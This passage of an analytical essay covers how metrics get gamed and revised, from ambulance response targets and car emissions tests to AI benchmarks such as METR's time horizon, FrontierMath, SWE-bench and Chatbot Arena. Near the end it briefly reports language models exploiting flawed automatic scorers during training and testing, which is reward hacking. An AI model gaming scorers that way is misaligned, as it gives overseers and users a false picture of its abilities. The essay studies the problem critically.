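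They found a similar problem in primary schools, but there the central government was among those misled. According to the Center for Global Development, the think tank that published their work, several countries abolished school fees and began paying schools a grant for each pupil. Before the change, official enrolment exceeded survey estimates by 2.4 percentage points. Afterwards the gap grew by roughly 10 points. Comparing the gap before and after a reward begins gives stronger evidence than measuring it once, because a difference that was always there cannot explain the growth.

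Surveys are an unreliable standard, however. *Reply to comments on Monitoring vaccination coverage* lists four successive surveys in Nigeria that put DTP3 coverage at 35%, 68%, 45% and 38%. In the second survey, 43 of the 68 percentage points came from families' recall, because most children had no vaccination card. For Pakistan in 2012, two surveys gave 65% and 81%. A commentator for the Center for Global Development also objected that Lim's team drew on almost 200 surveys but tested only one explanation for the gap, whether a country had an agreement with GAVI. Survey errors this large make the estimated gap for any one country unreliable. They would bias the average gap only if they were different for the vaccine tied to payments, or changed after the payments began.

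Some of the reported progress was real. *Has Gavi lived up to its promise?* repeated its analysis using only household surveys and estimated that GAVI's support raised coverage of the diphtheria vaccine by 8.2 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 2.5 to 14.0. Measles coverage rose by 11.2 points. GAVI paid no bonus for measles, so its other help to health services probably caused much of the improvement.

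### What counts as success: the eight-minute ambulance target

From 2001, English ambulance services had to reach 75% of category A calls, those that might be immediately life-threatening, within eight minutes. The next year, the government made this target a large part of each service's published "star rating". A service that reached fewer than 65% of these calls in time could get zero stars, and its chief executive could lose their job.

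Bevan and Hamblin (2009), in *Hitting and missing targets by ambulance services for emergency calls*, report that 3 of 32 services met the target in 2000–01 and 26 of 31 met it by 2004–05. But inspectors from the Commission for Health Improvement, the health service's regulator at the time, found that staff at one service had "corrected" times of more than eight minutes to bring them under the limit. The Commission then examined every service in England.

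The analysts checked for altered response times using only the recorded times themselves. The number of calls normally falls smoothly as response time increases. Where the number dropped abruptly at eight minutes, the analysts fitted a line to the number of calls between 7:01 and 8:00 and used it to predict the number between 8:01 and 9:00. In most of these cases, the recorded number fell outside the 95% prediction interval. Around a third of services had altered times by hand.

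A cluster of response times at eight minutes can have an innocent cause. One service had spikes at every whole minute because staff rounded the times they entered. Faster driving could also move some calls from nine minutes to eight, but crews can't time their arrival to the second, so this would more likely produce a gradual rise and fall around eight minutes than a sharp drop just after it.

The Commission estimated that even the most dramatic corrections improved a service's result by at most 6%, while reported performance had risen by up to 20%. Services also made little progress on the standard that did not count towards their star ratings. Throughout these years, only one service reached 75% of its less urgent calls within eight minutes. Services had evidently put real effort into meeting the target that did count.

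Bevan and Hamblin worry more about two weaknesses in the definition. Each service decided which calls were category A, and the share of calls in that category varied fivefold across the country. Services also started the clock at different times, though it was supposed to start once staff had taken down the details of the call. If an ambulance arrives 8 minutes 40 seconds after the call connects, a service that starts the clock on connection misses the target, while one that first spends a minute taking down the details records 7:40 and meets it, and neither service's records look altered.

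A 2005 review moved the start of the clock to the moment the call connected, but the tighter wording did not help much without anyone checking the records. An audit the next year still found six of 31 services recording times inaccurately. Some had started the clock late or failed to synchronise it with the paramedics' clocks, and some had changed a call's category afterwards to suit the time achieved. In Wiltshire, which the Commission had already named among the worst offenders, staff changed the times of nearly 600 category A calls between April 2005 and July 2006.

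Later rules address some of these points. NHS England's *AmbSYS specification* (2019) has separate sections on clock start and the recategorisation of calls. According to the Nuffield Trust's *Ambulance response times*, the target for life-threatening calls is now an average of seven minutes, and the clock stops only when the most appropriate vehicle arrives. Under the old rule, a paramedic on a motorbike could stop the clock even if the patient needed an ambulance. Using an average also removes the reward for cutting an arrival time from 8:01 to 7:59. Ambulance services have consistently missed their response-time targets since early 2021, so the better definition has not guaranteed flattering results.

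### The conditions of the test: car fuel consumption

The European Union limits the average carbon dioxide emissions of each carmaker's new cars, measured in grams per kilometre. A carmaker that exceeds its limit pays €95 per excess gram for every car sold, so exceeding it by 5 grams across a million cars costs €475 million. Until 2017 the emissions figure came from a laboratory test called the New European Driving Cycle. The test lasted about 20 minutes at an average of 34 kilometres an hour, in a warm room with the air conditioning off, and carmakers could declare a value up to 4% below the one they measured.

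The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research group, compared the official figures with fuel records from drivers and leasing companies. Cars built in 2001 used about 8% more fuel than their official figures, and those built in 2017 used 39% more. The driving cycle had stayed the same, but carmakers had learned to prepare vehicles for the test and to fit technology that saved more fuel in the laboratory than on the road. Heavier traffic and wider use of air conditioning probably added to the gap, and drivers who keep fuel logs may not be typical, but neither is likely to explain a fivefold rise. The gap was separate from the 2015 Volkswagen scandal, which involved illegal software and nitrogen oxides.

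From September 2017 the EU phased in a longer and faster test, the Worldwide Harmonised Light Vehicles Test Procedure. To link the two tests, regulators planned to derive each carmaker's later limits from its 2020 results under the new one. This gave carmakers an incentive to declare high values, since a higher starting point would make the later limits easier to meet. In 2018 the European Commission reported that carmakers were declaring values on average 4.5% higher than they had measured. The EU then based the starting point on measured values.

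The gap has begun to widen again. The ICCT found that for conventional cars in Germany, it grew from about 8% in 2018 to 14% in 2022. Some of that rise is due to the inflated early declarations, which made the gap look unusually small in the first years.

EU law now requires a second measure of fuel use. New cars registered since 2021 must carry a device that records fuel use and distance, and the Commission must use the data to monitor the gap between actual and official fuel use and prevent it from growing. Its first results, in 2024, covered cars registered in 2021. Petrol cars used 23.7% more fuel than their official figures and diesels 18.1% more. Manufacturers supply some of the readings and inspection garages collect others, so the Commission can check one set against the other. However, penalties still depend on the laboratory figure, so manufacturers are not penalised if the monitoring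 shows a growing gap.

Plug-in hybrids have a much wider gap between official and real emissions, because their official figure depends on an assumption about how often owners drive on electricity. A 2025 analysis by the campaign group Transport & Environment put the assumed electric share at 84% and the real share at 27%. With those shares, a hybrid that emits 150 grams per kilometre on petrol and nothing on its battery would have an official figure of 24 grams and a real one of about 110. The analysis found that hybrids registered in 2023 emitted nearly five times their official value. The Commission had found three and a half times for those registered in 2021. The EU is lowering the assumed electric share in two steps, in 2025 and 2027.

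### Who calculates the score: Doing Business

For almost two decades the World Bank ranked economies by how easy their rules made it to run a firm. For its *Doing Business* report, the Bank asked lawyers and other experts about standard cases, such as the steps and cost of registering a company of a given size in each economy's largest city. It combined the answers into scores on ten topics and ranked up to 190 economies by their average score. Governments advertised their positions, and some set a target rank.

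The Bank revised the method several times in the 2010s. Chile fell from 34th in the 2014 edition to 57th in the 2017 edition, mostly under a left-wing president. In January 2018 Paul Romer, then the Bank's chief economist, told *The Wall Street Journal* that business conditions had not worsened on the earlier measures, and he apologised to Chile. He later withdrew his suggestion of political motives, and an outside review for the Bank found no evidence of manipulation. Even honest revisions can mislead readers who treat ranks from different methods as one series. A country's rank, like a model's mean win rate, can also fall because others improve.

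In 2020 the Bank suspended the report after staff raised concerns about altered data. Its review that December recalculated four ranks:

| Economy | Edition | Published rank | Corrected rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 2018 | 78 | 85 |
| Saudi Arabia | 2020 | 62 | 63 |
| United Arab Emirates | 2020 | 16 | 16 |
| Azerbaijan | 2020 | 34 | 28 |

Three of the four countries moved by at least one place in the rankings, and the data changes had lowered Azerbaijan's position. In September 2021 the law firm WilmerHale attributed the changes to China's data to pressure that the Bank's senior leadership applied while the Bank was seeking more capital from its member countries. Kristalina Georgieva, the Bank's chief executive when the changes were made, rejected the firm's account of her role. The board of the International Monetary Fund, which she led by then, concluded that the evidence did not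 conclusively show that she had acted improperly. The Bank ended *Doing Business* the same day it released the firm's report.

Its successor, *Business Ready*, first appeared in October 2024 and covered 50 economies. It supplements expert opinion with surveys of firms. The Bank publishes the manual, the detailed data and the means to reproduce the scores, so anyone can check the arithmetic or recalculate an old edition under a new rule. If someone changed an expert's answer before publication, outsiders would still struggle to detect it. *Business Ready* also has no single overall ranking, so there is less to gain from altering one figure, although a newspaper can create its own ranking by averaging the published scores.

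### Real gains and the choice of cases

The same English star ratings that encouraged staff to alter ambulance times probably shortened hospital waits. Bevan and Hamblin review several studies that compared England with Wales and Scotland, where governments also set waiting-time targets but did not publicly rank hospitals by them. Waits fell dramatically in England but at first grew longer in Wales and Scotland. England also increased its health spending, though one study they cite found that differences in total funding did not explain the differences in performance. Some hospitals also gamed the targets by keeping patients in ambulances outside until staff were confident of seeing them within the four-hour limit for emergency departments.

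An experiment in Wisconsin supports the idea that public exposure changes behaviour. Researchers rated 24 hospitals, published one group's results widely, and gave another group its results privately. The hospitals in the public report made significantly greater efforts to improve than the private group or hospitals that received no report. In New York, published death rates after heart surgery fell to the lowest in the country, but other researchers found that such reports also give surgeons a reason to refuse difficult patients. Bevan and Hamblin conclude that if nobody wants to game a measure, probably nobody takes it seriously, so safeguards against gaming should be built in from the start.

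In all five cases, the problem arose from something that an interested party controlled: the choice of lessons, the clinic records, the start of the clock, the preparation of a test car or the files behind a ranking. More precise definitions could leave less room for some of these problems. Detecting them required records that the interested party didn't control, or a statistical pattern it had not thought to hide.

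Known failures cannot show how common such failures are, because people investigate results that look too good and can do so only where a second record exists. The cases also become famous because they are extreme. In a rare look at the ordinary case, reardon and colleagues matched 628 two-year changes on state tests with NAEP results for the same grade and subject between 2009 and 2024, leaving out the pandemic years. On average, state scores rose about 0.045 standard deviations more than NAEP scores. The Texas gap in fourth-grade reading, converted to two years, was two to four times as large. Between 2011 and 2013, the average gap was almost zero.

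That average has a selection problem because it includes only states that had kept their test comparable for two years. Between 2013 and 2015, when many states adopted new tests, only 17% of the series had a comparable scale, so for most of the country nobody could have measured how far gains in state test scores exceeded gains in learning.

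## AI benchmarks that were revised

Organisations that revise an AI benchmark can lose the comparison between new scores and old ones, as can American states that replaced their school tests. But the organisations can run old systems on the new test if those systems are still available. Several have published scores from before and after a revision, which show how far a score can move when the system has not changed. These records are weaker evidence about motives and undeclared changes, because the organisation that revised the benchmark usually also wrote the account of the revision.

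### METR's time horizon

To estimate a time horizon, METR gives an AI system a set of tasks, mostly in software, and estimates how long each would take a skilled person. It then fits a curve relating the system's success rate to these time estimates. The 50% horizon is the task length, in human time, at which the curve predicts success half the time.

*Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026) describes a revision to the benchmark's tasks and harness. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and altered 53 others, which took the total from 170 to 228. The tasks it removed or altered generally had confusing descriptions, scoring errors or loopholes that systems could exploit. METR also needed harder tasks, so it raised the number that take a person eight hours or more from 14 to 31. It has measured human times for only five of those 31 and estimated the rest.

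METR recalculated the horizons of 14 of the 33 models it had measured before. Some of the others were no longer available, and some were too far behind the leaders to affect the trend. The old and new estimates for six of the models, in minutes, were:

| Model | Old version | Version 1.1 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (0314) | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| GPT-4 (1106) | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | +7% |
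| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

Most of these changes lie within the old margins of error, but together they make progress look faster. From the later GPT-4 to GPT-5, the horizon grew 16-fold under the old version and 59-fold under the new one. Someone who took GPT-4's figure from an old chart and GPT-5's from a new one would calculate 25-fold growth, which matches neither version.

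METR's estimate of the horizon's doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. This raises the implied annual growth from 4.6-fold to 6.9-fold, a larger change than METR's description of progress as 20% more rapid suggests. The estimate for the period since 2019 stayed at 196 days, partly because METR had to reuse the old estimates for the earliest models.

METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different distribution of difficulty because it had no rigid criteria for selecting them. It judged the new set better and "worth this slight change in the quantity being estimated". METR's own account describes benchmark drift, although METR disclosed the change and kept the old estimates.

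METR also ran five models on the old tasks in both harnesses to check how much of the change came from the new harness. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon rose from 122 minutes to 164, and o3's fell from 94 to 78. There was no consistent direction across the five models. Three models that attempted the new tasks in both harnesses had nearly the same horizon in each. METR therefore attributes most of the revision's effect to the tasks and to random variation between runs.

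Five weeks later METR corrected the calculation itself. METR (2026), in *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, gives the curve as

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(\log h - \log t)}}$$

where $p$ is the predicted chance of success, $t$ is the human time for the task, $h$ is the 50% horizon and $\beta$ is the steepness of the curve. The software that fitted the curve had included a penalty on steep slopes, which METR now considers a mistake. It made every curve slightly too flat. The strongest models had attempted few tasks longer than their horizons, so little data held the far end of the curve in place, and a flatter curve reached 50% later. On 3 March 2026 METR made the penalty too small to matter, which cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. It needed no new tests because it could recalculate from stored results.

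Under METR's method, a model's 50% horizon can still fall when its results strictly improve. When METR edited the record of Claude Opus 4.6 so that the model passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon nearly doubled to more than two hours. Occasional failures on easy tasks flatten the curve, so removing them made it steeper and it crossed 50% at a shorter task length. A reader who followed only the 50% horizon could mistake an improvement in reliability for a decline in ability.

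METR also tried other reasonable analysis choices. For Opus 4.6, the alternative curves gave 50% horizons that differed by a factor of about 1.5. Leaving out the 15% of tasks that are public cut the horizon from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. METR suspects the drop comes from a handful of research-engineering tasks on which Opus 4.6 did unusually well. It could also suggest that the model had trained on the public tasks, but Anthropic told METR that it had not, and METR's simple checks found no sign of memorisation. Most of the alternative estimates fall within the published margins of error, which often span a factor of two in each direction.

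Each of these choices is defensible, so an organisation that picked one after seeing the results could move a leading model's horizon by hours without writing anything false. To guard against this, METR's tracker, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, links to the data and code, keeps the original series beside the current one, and lists each update by date.

That openness lets outsiders repeat the analysis. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) used the same 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty for an AI system rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty barely rose between 2 and 30 minutes of human time. A model can therefore go from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one much more easily than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains.

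Another reanalysis, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), examines how METR estimates the time people need for each task. METR averages the times of people who succeeded. Accounting for failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. METR's own change of tasks had shortened the doubling time since 2023 by 21%, so the trend seems to depend more on which tasks METR includes than on how analysts treat the human times. ErnestScribbler could not test whether stronger people had attempted the harder tasks, which would bias the trend.

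By May 2026, METR's time horizon tracker carried a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. METR published a further update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report in MIT Technology Review, METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. In one task, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff found useful. Such work needs a human judge, so a definition that covers it must also specify who judges and by what standard. A time horizon that combined such work with automatically scored tasks would measure something different from the 2025 original, even under the same name.

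### Corrected questions in FrontierMath and SWE-bench

A benchmark's administrator can also find that the answer key is wrong. FrontierMath is a set of unpublished mathematics problems, and its hardest group, Tier 4, is at research level. The research organisation Epoch AI announced on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page in May 2026 that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. It promised new scores after people had checked the flagged problems.

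The corrected version followed on 12 June. The changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) lists 123 corrected problems and 5 removed ones in Tiers 1 to 3, and 12 corrected and 7 removed in Tier 4. The changes affected 147 of the original 350 problems (42%), including 19 of the 50 in Tier 4. If the answer key had been wrong for all 19, a mathematician who solved every Tier 4 problem correctly would have scored 62%.

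Removing problems can raise a system's score without any new correct answers. A system that had solved 20 of the 50 Tier 4 problems, none of them among the seven removed, would go from 40% to 46.5%. Correcting the answer key can raise the score further if the system had given correct answers that were marked wrong under the old key.

Epoch published new FrontierMath scores for a selection of notable models and kept the first version of the benchmark available. Scores rose across the board and rankings stayed broadly similar, according to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, which relays Epoch's announcements. The errors therefore did little harm to anyone using the benchmark to rank models, but mattered more to anyone who read a score as the share of hard mathematics that AI can do.

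Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026), published two days after the correction, reported that the leading model scored 88% on Tier 4 of the corrected test. That leaves about five unsolved problems for distinguishing later models.

SWE-bench gives an AI system real faults to fix in public software projects, then runs tests on the result. In 2024 OpenAI and the benchmark's creators revised it by releasing SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 problems that human reviewers had screened. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 of those 500, chosen because models often failed them. At least 59.4% of the audited problems, or about 82, had tests that rejected correct solutions. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training.

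These two flaws reinforce each other. If a test accepts only one way of fixing a bug, a system that has memorized the original fix passes, while one that works out a different correct fix fails. The benchmark therefore rewards memorization most on the problems with the most restrictive tests.

OpenAI audited problems where it expected to find errors, so the 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark. The 82 flawed problems it found mean that at least 16% of the full set is flawed. An audit that starts from failures is also likely to miss tests so loose that they accept wrong solutions, because those problems show up as successes. Repairs based on such an audit will therefore tend to raise scores. A reviewer who also checked a random sample of passed problems could estimate how much the errors inflate scores as well as how much they depress them.

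OpenAI called for developers to retire SWE-bench Verified rather than repair it again, and in September Epoch rated the benchmark "Flawed". In late November, thezvi reported in *AI #196* that Epoch's reviews had found severe issues in some common benchmarks.

### Scoring rules, harnesses and outside services

ARC-AGI-3 consists of unfamiliar interactive environments that humans can solve but that AI systems at first almost entirely failed. When the ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026, the highest score its paper reported for a leading model was 0.37%, by Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. In the paper's April revision, the highest was 0.50%, by Claude Opus 4.6. The rescoring changed which model ranked first, but the best score remained far below human performance.

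The choice of harness made a much larger difference in September. On the day OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra launched, ARC Prize published two results for it, 37 points apart. The model scored 62.7% on the Standard harness, which is the same for all companies' models, and 99.9% on a "Provider Adapter" harness, which uses features OpenAI designed to manage what the model keeps in its working context. Both results are valid, but the 99.9% measures the model together with its developer's tools, which may be closer to what a customer uses. ARC Prize treats the Standard score as the like-for-like figure for comparing models. A chart that showed an earlier model's Standard score beside the 99.9% would present the effect of the tools as progress in the models.

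Sometimes a benchmark's administrator does not control the scorer. Stanford's HELM measured the toxicity of models' answers with Perspective, an automatic rating service from Google's Jigsaw unit. Jigsaw retrained the service from time to time to correct weaknesses and biases. In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) rescored the same answers from all the models in HELM with a newer version of Perspective, and the ranking of the models changed. A researcher who compared a new model's score from the current service with an older model's published score could have credited the new model with an improvement that came from the retraining.

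"Perspective score" does not fully specify a data source, because it names a service and not a fixed version of it. HELM's saved answers made a fair comparison possible, because anyone could score them all again on the same day. Jigsaw has announced that it will end the service after 2026. Researchers will then need a different scorer and will be unable to run Perspective alongside it.

### Which scores developers feature

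Developers can see their results before choosing which ones to put in a launch announcement. When OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra, it said the model "saturates ARC-AGI-3", which fits the 99.9% result but not the 62.7% one. Both results were public, so a careful reader could find the lower one, but readers can't find a result that a developer gets from a private test and leaves out.

This freedom is worth a good deal. Suppose two models are equally good, and their developers test them on ten independent benchmarks where chance alone decides which comes out ahead. The probability that the first model leads on at least three of the ten is

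$$1 - \frac{1 + 10 + 45}{1024} \approx 0.95.$$

Its developer can therefore nearly always fill a three-row table with wins, and the second developer can usually do the same with other benchmarks. Real benchmarks overlap, so their results are less independent, but developers can also choose which harnesses, time limits and rival models to use.

Selective reporting of AI benchmarks closely resembles outcome switching in medical trials in one respect, because people who know the results decide which measures readers see. But AI developers generally don't register a plan that readers could check the announcement against, so a developer may have omitted a benchmark to hide a bad result, because it never ran the test, or because it had good reason to distrust the test.

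OpenAI's case against SWE-bench Verified shows why it is hard for outsiders to judge a developer's reason for dropping a benchmark. Tests that reject correct answers are a good reason to drop one, but a company could give the same explanation when its real reason is that a rival has overtaken it. Outsiders can distinguish these cases better with evidence that anyone can check, such as a list of the defective problems, than with the announcement alone. It would also help if the developer published its list of benchmarks, harnesses and scoring rules before testing and reported every result afterwards. It could still add a benchmark later if it labelled the benchmark as an addition.

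Independent testers also select which models to report on. METR states that its tracker is not a complete record of the most capable models, because it has limited capacity and skips some releases. Its policy is to publish an estimate once the model is public and METR can stand behind the figure. This policy removes most of the reason to suspect that a missing score is a bad one, although METR still decides which figures it can stand behind.

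### Version numbers and reruns

A version label is the simplest protection against comparing scores from different versions of a test. Inspect Evals, a public collection of AI tests, labels each test with a number and a letter, such as 3-A. The UK AI Security Institute's *Comparing Evaluation Results Over Time* explains that the number goes up when a change could affect results, such as a new scoring rule, dataset, prompt or time limit. The letter changes when only the commands for running the test are different. Scores from 3-A and 3-B are comparable, but scores from 3-A and 4-B may not be.

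The institute illustrates this with MLE-bench, which tests machine-learning engineering. Version 3-A skipped a competition that had become unavailable. A week later, version 4-B raised the time limit for each problem to six minutes. If someone tests GPT-4o on version 3 and GPT-5 on version 4, the newer model may score higher because it had more time.

Evaluators can restore the comparison by running the older model again on the new version, called *backfilling*, or by installing the old version and running the newer model on it. In the institute's made-up scores, GPT-4o gets 90.9% on version 3 and GPT-5 gets 95.5% on version 4, a gap of 4.6 points. The gap is 3.5 points with both models on version 4 and 3.1 points with both on version 3. Matching the versions removes a bias, but the test is small and its standard errors are mostly around 6 points, so none of these gaps would be good evidence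 that one model is better.

A version label also depends on someone recognising that a change affects results. A test's maintainers would notice a longer time limit, but they may not know that an outside scoring service has retrained its model. Like the change record on USAID's reference sheet, the label doesn't show how much a revision changed the figures.

Fully rerunning models on a revised benchmark is the most reliable way to compare their scores, but it is also the most expensive, especially for agents that work for hours on each task. Models that their developers have withdrawn can't be rerun at all. Older models can also require extra engineering, and METR would have had to rebuild part of its harness to retest GPT-2 and GPT-3.

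### Linking an old scale to a new one

The standard example of what happens when scores from different versions of a test aren't linked comes from American schools. In 1986, results from NAEP, the federal test, appeared to show that reading among 9- and 17-year-olds had dropped sharply in two years. Few specialists believed that children's reading could change so fast. The test's managers had changed the order and context of the questions and the time allowed, although many of the questions were the same as in 1984.

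To measure the effect of the changes in procedure, researchers later tested randomly equivalent groups of pupils under the 1984 and 1986 procedures, so any difference in scores had to come from the test. Beaton and Zwick (1990), in *The Effect of Changes in the National Assessment*, concluded that the changes accounted for much of the apparent decline. Their advice, "When measuring change, do not change the measure," has become a maxim in the field.

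NAEP's researchers needed separate groups because a child who has taken one version remembers it. An AI model can take both versions from the same starting point, as long as its developer does not train it in between. This makes it easy to collect the data for linking scores on the two versions, though choosing the formula is harder.

Suppose model A scores 70 on an old test and 50 on its replacement, while model C scores 40 on the old test and 20 on the new one. Model B was released later and has taken only the new test, scoring 60, so its score on the old test has to be estimated.

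A *ratio link* assumes that old scores are a fixed multiple of new ones. Through A, it gives B

$$60 \times \frac{70}{50} = 84,$$

and through C it gives $60 \times 40/20 = 120$, which is impossible on a test with a maximum of 100. A *difference link* assumes that the new test lowers every score by the same number of points. A and C both lost 20, so it gives $60 + 20 = 80$ through either.

The agreement favours the difference link here but does not prove it. It rests on only two models, and both scored lower than B on the new test, so applying the link to B extends it beyond the range that has been checked. The link also fails for high scores, because it would give a model with 85 on the new test a score of 105 on the old one. A link based on odds (the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one) avoids this because it never gives a score above 100. A's odds were 2.33 times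 as high on the old test as on the new one, and C's were 2.67 times as high. B's odds on the new test are 60 to 40, or 1.5. Multiplying 1.5 by each factor and converting back to a score gives B an estimated 78 on the old test using A's factor and 80 using C's.

The difference and odds links give nearly the same result for B, but for a model that scores 75 on the new test, the difference link would give 95 and the odds link 87.5 or 89. Scores on both tests from a few more models, especially strong ones, would show which formula fits.

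METR's figures show the same difficulty. When METR released version 1.1, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a horizon only from the old version, 173 minutes. Scaling it by GPT-5's change would have given 268 minutes, while scaling it by Claude Opus 4.5's change would have given 192. Costa's link fits a line to seven models, so it depends less on any one of them, but it still describes the average relation between the versions, not how a particular model's horizon would change. METR tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on the new tasks within a week, so no estimate was needed.

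If the old and new tests measure different abilities, no formula can reliably link their scores. For example, if the new test contains more open-ended work, a model trained mainly on problems with checkable answers may drop more than the others, and a link based on the others will predict its old score badly. When different linking models give widely different answers, the tests may measure different abilities.

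### Freezing a flawed test or correcting it

The case for freezing a benchmark is strongest when it is used to measure change over time. Errors that affect all models about equally leave the ranking and much of the trend intact, as the similar rankings before and after the FrontierMath correction suggest. A frozen test also gives its administrator no chance to favour anyone. This matters when the administrator depends on a company whose models it tests, and OpenAI supports FrontierMath. Nothing in the record of the correction suggests favouritism, but readers could not have ruled it out from the scores alone.

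Freezing a flawed benchmark does more harm as models improve. For example, if a test of 100 problems has five wrong answers in its key, two weak models that score 30 and 40 differ mostly on sound problems, so the errors hardly affect their ranking. But a model that solves everything correctly scores 95, while one that has memorised the key scores 100, so the errors rank them in the wrong order. OpenAI described this problem in SWE-bench Verified.

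Correcting a benchmark makes sense once its errors are large compared with the differences people want to measure. The earlier version can remain available, as METR and Epoch both chose to do, so that a historian can use the frozen test and a buyer can use the corrected one. Linking the two versions requires models that can be run on both, and fewer remain as developers withdraw older models. An administrator who expects to revise a benchmark can save the models' full answers, as HELM did, and run the old and new versions together before the older models are withdrawn.

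## AI systems and developers that adapt to the metric

Freezing a benchmark stops its administrator from changing what the scores mean, but the companies that build AI systems can still learn what raises a score, and the systems can still get credit for work they haven't done.

### Three routes to a higher score

A developer can adapt to a benchmark by testing several variants of a model and publishing only the best result, or by training the model on material that resembles the questions.

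Training can also reward the wrong thing without anyone intending it. Developers improve many models by reinforcement learning, using an automatic scorer to reward successful attempts. If the scorer accepts a faulty answer, training makes that kind of answer more common. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) cites an experiment by Denison and colleagues (2024) in which language models trained on simple tasks with exploitable scorers could then exploit the scorers of more complex tasks.

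A model can also exploit the scorer during the test. Earlier training may have encouraged this, but the wording of the task also affects whether the model does it.

All three routes leave the written metric definition unchanged, but the resulting score doesn't always comply with it. A developer that tests 20 variants and publishes the best complies unless the definition limits the number of entries. A developer that trains on similar questions also complies, because a definition usually covers the test and not how the developer built the model. If the definition counts a task as solved whenever the program passes the tests, a model that passes by exploiting the scorer complies too. If the definition also requires the model to follow the rules of the task, that score is wrong, and anyone who checks the run can reject it.

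### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, ranks models by public vote. A visitor types a question, reads answers from two anonymous models and picks the better one. The site fits a Bradley-Terry model to the votes, which gives each model $i$ a strength $\pi_i$ such that

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{\pi_i}{\pi_i + \pi_j},$$

and then converts the strengths to scores. On the site's scale, a model with a 50-point lead wins about 57% of the votes. Visitors keep asking new questions, so developers can't simply train on a fixed list of items.

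*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined data from about 2 million of these contests, covering 243 models between January 2024 and April 2025. The researchers found that developers could test several variants in private and publish only the score of the one they chose to release. Meta tested 27 private variants before its Llama 4 release, and Google had 10 in the first three months of 2025. The researchers found no private variants from academic laboratories. Several of them worked at Cohere, whose own models compete on the leaderboard.

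LMArena, which operates the site, disputed much of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It said that its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024, that any developer could submit as many variants as the site had room for, and that it had tested nine for Cohere since the start of 2025. But it also promised that a future version of the policy would explicitly allow every developer to test several variants, which suggests that the existing policy was unclear about this.

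The two sides also disagree about how much private testing raises a model's score. In a simulation by Singh and colleagues, the best of 20 variants scored about 50 points more than a single entry. One summary line in their paper still gives about 100 points for 10 variants, apparently from an earlier simulation. LMArena ran its own simulation and found a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, but the gain shrank towards zero as new votes came in.

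Much of the gap comes from what each side simulated. LMArena simulated identical variants, so the top scorer could win only by luck. The variants in the other simulation differed in true strength, so choosing the top scorer also tended to select a model that voters preferred. Suppose a developer tests 20 variants whose true scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, with a measurement error whose standard deviation is 10. On average, the top score will be about 42 points above the variants' mean. Only about 8 of those points come from luck, and the rest will remain however many new votes are added.

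*Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note on LMArena's side of the dispute, draws the same distinction and argues that part of a benchmark's job is to help developers choose their best model. This is a fair defence of the winner's score but a weaker defence of the ranking, because a rival that enters only one variant misses most of those 42 points and can finish lower with equally good models. The lasting part of the gain shows only that Arena's visitors prefer the chosen variant, which may not be the best for other purposes.

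Singh and colleagues also tried private testing on the real leaderboard. They entered two identical copies of Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B, which scored 1,069 and 1,052. LMArena replied that the margins of error, roughly 20 points either way, overlap. The gap is ordinary noise, but it was large enough for four other models to rank between the copies. Two different variants of the larger Aya-Vision-32B finished 38 points apart, with nine models between them.

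Developers that test on Arena also receive visitors' questions, which they can use for training. To estimate the benefit, the researchers trained three versions of a small Cohere model that differed only in how much of their training data came from Arena. They then compared each version's answers with those of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 Arena questions. Another AI model judged the answers.

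| Training data from Arena | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, while the score on MMLU's exam questions fell slightly. As with Kentucky's school tests, the gain on one measure did not carry over to another. LMArena objected that ArenaHard is a fixed test without human votes, so the result doesn't apply to Arena. Singh and colleagues point out that ArenaHard's rankings correlate 98.6% with Arena's. That correlation might weaken for models trained on Arena data, as Goodhart would have predicted. The experiment is good evidence that a developer can raise its ArenaHard score by training on Arena data, and weaker evidence that it can do the same on the public leaderboard.

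Arena has since tightened its rules. According to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, last updated on 30 April 2026, developers may still test several variants in private. After a developer releases one of them, Arena marks that variant's score as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. This deals with the 8 points of luck in the example but not with the advantage of having 20 variants to choose from. Singh and colleagues had recommended that Arena publish every variant's score and limit how many each developer can test at once, for example to three. Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, criticized Arena's first reply to the study on related grounds, saying that unpublished scores hide how well a company is doing at building useful models.

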